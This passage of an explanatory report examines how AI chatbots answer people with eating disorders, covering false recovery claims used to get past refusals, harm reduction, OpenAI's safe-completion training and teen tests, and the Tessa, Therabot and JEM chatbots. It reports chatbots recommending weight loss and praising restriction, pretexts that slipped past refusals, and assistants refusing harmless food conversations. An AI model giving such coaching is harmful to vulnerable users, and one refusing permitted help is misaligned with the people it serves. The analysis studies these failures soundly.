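Even if the objection is entirely true, it applies mainly to flat refusals, because a tailored decline gives her something to respond to. An assistant that is always available, and that she finds easier to talk to than people, could also isolate her. WellnessBot probably helped one participant more by suggesting that she talk to her husband than it would have by continuing the conversation. Suggesting that a teenager talk to her family might go badly if they praise her weight loss, so the assistant should ask whom she trusts before it recommends anyone.

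### Exceptions for people in recovery

People in recovery sometimes need to discuss the subjects that a cautious model avoids. They may want a meal plan, an explanation of what starvation does to digestion, or help with the guilt that follows a meal. But other users might falsely claim to be in recovery to get past a refusal. This worry is realistic, since innocent pretexts sometimes worked for researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

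How much a false claim matters depends on what the user gets by making it. Someone who lies about being in recovery gains very little from a meal plan with enough food in it, because the plan is of little use for starving. But a detailed list of dangerous behaviours to avoid would make the lie worthwhile. A developer can therefore allow exceptions wherever the reply would be safe even if the user were lying, and refuse them elsewhere.

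A model can still learn from a false claim of recovery that the conversation is about an eating disorder. In the controlled experiments, models generally responded more carefully once they had that information. A claim to be a clinician or a novelist doesn't help the model in this way, and it often comes with a request for details that would be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A dietitian who needs those details can consult textbooks and colleagues, and a developer could offer them in a separate product that checks professional credentials.

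A drawback of this rule is that the model will withhold information that some people in recovery want, because it is not safe for everyone. They would still get a reply that deals with their situation.

### What clinicians mean by harm reduction

Harm reduction means accepting that a person may continue a dangerous behaviour for now and trying to limit the damage. Needle exchanges for people who inject drugs are the best-known example. In anorexia, clinicians discuss it mainly for adults who have been ill for many years and have had several treatments without lasting benefit.

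Touyz and colleagues tested a treatment of this general kind in *Treating severe and enduring anorexia nervosa* (2013). They randomly assigned 63 adults who had been ill for at least seven years to one of two talking therapies, both aimed mainly at quality of life rather than weight gain. Both groups improved, and about 85% of the participants stayed to the end, a high rate for a disorder whose patients often leave treatment. But the trial had no comparison group in which weight gain was the main aim, so it can't show that focusing on quality of life produced these results.

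Bianchi, Stanley and Sutandar argue in *The Ethical Defensibility of Harm Reduction and Eating Disorders* (2021) that harm reduction can be justified for some patients with severe and enduring illness. The alternative for such a patient may be compulsory treatment that has already failed to help her, or no contact with a clinician. A clinic that asks less of her might at least be able to keep seeing her.

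Other clinicians fear that lower expectations become a way of giving up. The dispute sharpened in 2022, when Gaudiani, Bogetz and Yager proposed criteria for "terminal" anorexia. Guarda and colleagues replied that the term was dangerous and that nobody could define it. Harm reduction doesn't imply that a patient is dying, but both debates depend on whether anyone can tell who will not recover. Eddy and colleagues found in a 2017 study that about 31% of patients with anorexia had recovered after nine years and about 63% after 22 years. A clinician who stopped aiming for recovery at year nine would have given up on many patients who later recovered. Starvation also affects thinking, so a patient's wish to be left alone may itself be a symptom.

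A chatbot can copy only a small part of this practice. In a clinic, harm reduction comes with blood tests, heart monitoring and an agreed point at which the patient goes to a hospital. The clinician also knows that this patient has been ill for 15 years and will probably carry on whatever anyone says. A chatbot that gave the same advice on limiting the damage from a behaviour would also give it to a 14-year-old who had never tried the behaviour. That is a good reason to restrict its advice to danger signs and how to get care, even though some long-term patients have benefited from more detailed advice, like the woman who credited a pro-eating-disorder site with saving her teeth.

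### OpenAI's move from refusals to "safe completions"

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or extra caution". In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion". In both editions, OpenAI uses self-harm instructions as an example of harm that a model could cause simply by doing what a user asks, and describes such cases as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

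OpenAI lists three goals behind the Model Spec: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain its "license to operate". The first two are compatible for most questions about food, but they conflict when a user wants to starve herself, because helping her do so would cause serious harm.

OpenAI describes its training method in a 2025 paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The older method trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. The new method scores the reply instead. It penalizes replies that break the content policy, with larger penalties for more serious breaches, and rewards replies that stay within the policy for being useful, which can include explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that the method made the remaining failures less severe and the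 model substantially more helpful overall.

For the invented message about a strict diet, a good safe completion would be a tailored decline. But training that rewards usefulness could lead a model to give a partial refusal instead, offering a somewhat milder diet. Whether that breaches the policy depends on what the policy allows for a user who hasn't mentioned an illness. GPT-5's poor results in the watchdog tests are consistent with training having this effect, but they don't prove it, because the tests didn't isolate the training method.

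In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, after the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft. OpenAI instructs the model to take extra care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The instruction about secrecy is particularly relevant to anorexia, since teenagers with the illness ask about hiding food from their parents.

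OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, automatically gets the teenage version. It also said it was adding notifications about eating disorders for parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. OpenAI limits what these notifications tell parents, and the parental controls don't let them read the chats, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out.

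A notification could bring help to someone who would never ask for it, which no reply in a chat can do. But it could also lead users to log out before they mention an eating disorder. OpenAI applies lower thresholds for intervening on eating disorders to teenagers than to adults, although an adult with anorexia may be in just as much danger.

Other developers can use some of these rules. OpenAI has released teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for classifying content, and one of them covers harmful body ideals and behaviours. A companion platform could use that policy to check a character's replies before users see them, or to search old chats for chatbot coaches. Platforms are not obliged to do this, and a policy written for teenagers might block much adult conversation about dieting.

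### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card released on 6 August, contains its first separate test results for under-18s. OpenAI built the tests from difficult conversations, including adversarial ones and many that its models had handled badly. The scores measure how well each model followed the rules for teenagers, with 100% being perfect.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
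|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

Every model scored lowest on eating disorders. This agrees with the outside tests in which chatbots did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, though OpenAI may have collected harder conversations about eating. The company warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use, so they don't mean that one in five everyday replies is bad.

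The eating disorder score improved by about 17 points, but OpenAI also writes that it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. If the conversations were independent and each model answered the same number, a gap of that size would be significant with about 50 conversations. So either the eating disorder test was very small or OpenAI's statement about significance doesn't apply to every row. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations.

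A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and that eating disorders was one of the two that improved most. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats. If both claims hold for questions about food, Astra has improved on the two failures that matter most here. But the claim about harmless requests covers all subjects together, so a model could refuse fewer chemistry questions while still refusing to discuss dinner with someone who has anorexia.

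The tests leave out several things that this subject needs:

- The GPT-5.6 results for general users have no eating disorder category, so they can't show how an adult with anorexia would fare.
- The simulated long conversations in the same card cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not eating disorders as such.
- Astra's fixed set of jailbreak attempts is about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks.
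- OpenAI tested Astra's ability to notice danger from hints spread across a conversation, but only for self-harm and violence.

The last gap is the most unfortunate, because food restriction is often implicit. For the self-harm and violence tests, OpenAI also tried a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. A similar safeguard might detect a user who asks for a slightly smaller dinner every week, but it would require keeping a sensitive record of what she eats.

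OpenAI's main measure is whether a reply contains anything its policy forbids. A flat refusal and a thoughtful decline both pass, so a rising score could mean that the model has become kinder or only that it refuses more.

No outside group appears to have repeated the under-18 tests. OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the conversations, and has used language models to grade replies in tests of the same type. In its 2025 work on users in distress, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies. Such advice probably improves a model, but it isn't an independent check of the result.

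Common Sense Media called the eating disorder notifications and the new tests "the right commitments", and added that nobody outside the company knows how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. According to TechRepublic, it found weak age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content. That test came before ChatGPT for Teens, so it can't show how the current version performs. OpenAI could settle part of the question by letting an outside team run its eating disorder conversations on whichever model is current, with clinicians grading the responses.

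### Chatbots built for eating disorders

Another approach is to send people to a chatbot that specialists have designed for them. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, calls for such chatbots, with cleaner training data, specialist trainers and monitoring after release. Until they exist, it advises patients to avoid AI therapists and companions. But it also describes a chatbot that failed despite its excellent pedigree.

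University researchers developed that chatbot, Tessa, with public funding to help prevent eating disorders, and the American charity NEDA offered it to the public. It originally used rules to select replies that people had written in advance. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among the women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

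According to Psychiatric Times, NEDA announced in March 2023 that Tessa would replace a telephone helpline that handled 70,000 calls a year. Users then found that Tessa recommended weight loss, vigorous exercise and frequent weighing, and NEDA withdrew it. Sharon Maxwell, the activist whom Winecoff and Klyman later interviewed, made the replies public. Kate Wells reported for NPR that Cass, the company running the software, had added generative AI to it. NEDA said it had not known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

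Tessa's bad advice was standard weight-loss advice, given to people who had come to the service because of an eating disorder. It didn't come from a jailbreak or a cruel persona. The trial tested a version with fixed replies, so it stopped being a guide to Tessa's safety once the software could compose its own. Any developer who updates a model after testing it faces the same problem.

The trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows that software that writes its own replies can also help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those at high risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight fell more in the Therabot group.

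The participants were at risk rather than known to have anorexia, and they had agreed to try a therapy chatbot, which someone who wants a coach might never open. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list also makes a benefit easier to show, because it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting any attention at all. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which would be hard to do for hundreds of millions of users. The trial is good evidence that a carefully supervised generative chatbot can help some people, but weak evidence about how a mainstream assistant should answer someone determined to restrict their eating.

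JEM, a chatbot available in Australia and Canada, avoids Tessa's problem because it still relies on rules. It teaches users about body image and eating disorders and leads them through short exercises drawn from psychotherapy. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, 2026) covers its first six months of public use. The 230 people who filled in a survey, aged 13 to 64, gave it average satisfaction scores of 76 in Australia and 79 in Canada, and rated it very easy to use. Between 75 and 276 people rated their mood and body image immediately before and after each exercise, and the changes ranged from very small to large.

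Both groups chose to respond, so the results probably leave out people who disliked JEM and left. There was no comparison group, and a better mood at the end of an exercise may not last until the next meal. Sharp presents the results as evidence about users' experience and grounds for further evaluation, and they support little more than that. WellnessBot's users were also satisfied, although some of its replies praised restriction.

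JEM's advantage is that clinicians can read everything it might say before any user does. Users can't turn it into a coach, because its fixed replies contain no coaching. But fixed replies also mean it can't respond to much that its designers didn't foresee, and someone who wants to talk about a fight with her mother may find it useless. A mainstream assistant could combine both methods, writing most of its reply freely but using clinician-approved wording for danger signs and routes to care, though it would still have to decide when a user needs that information.
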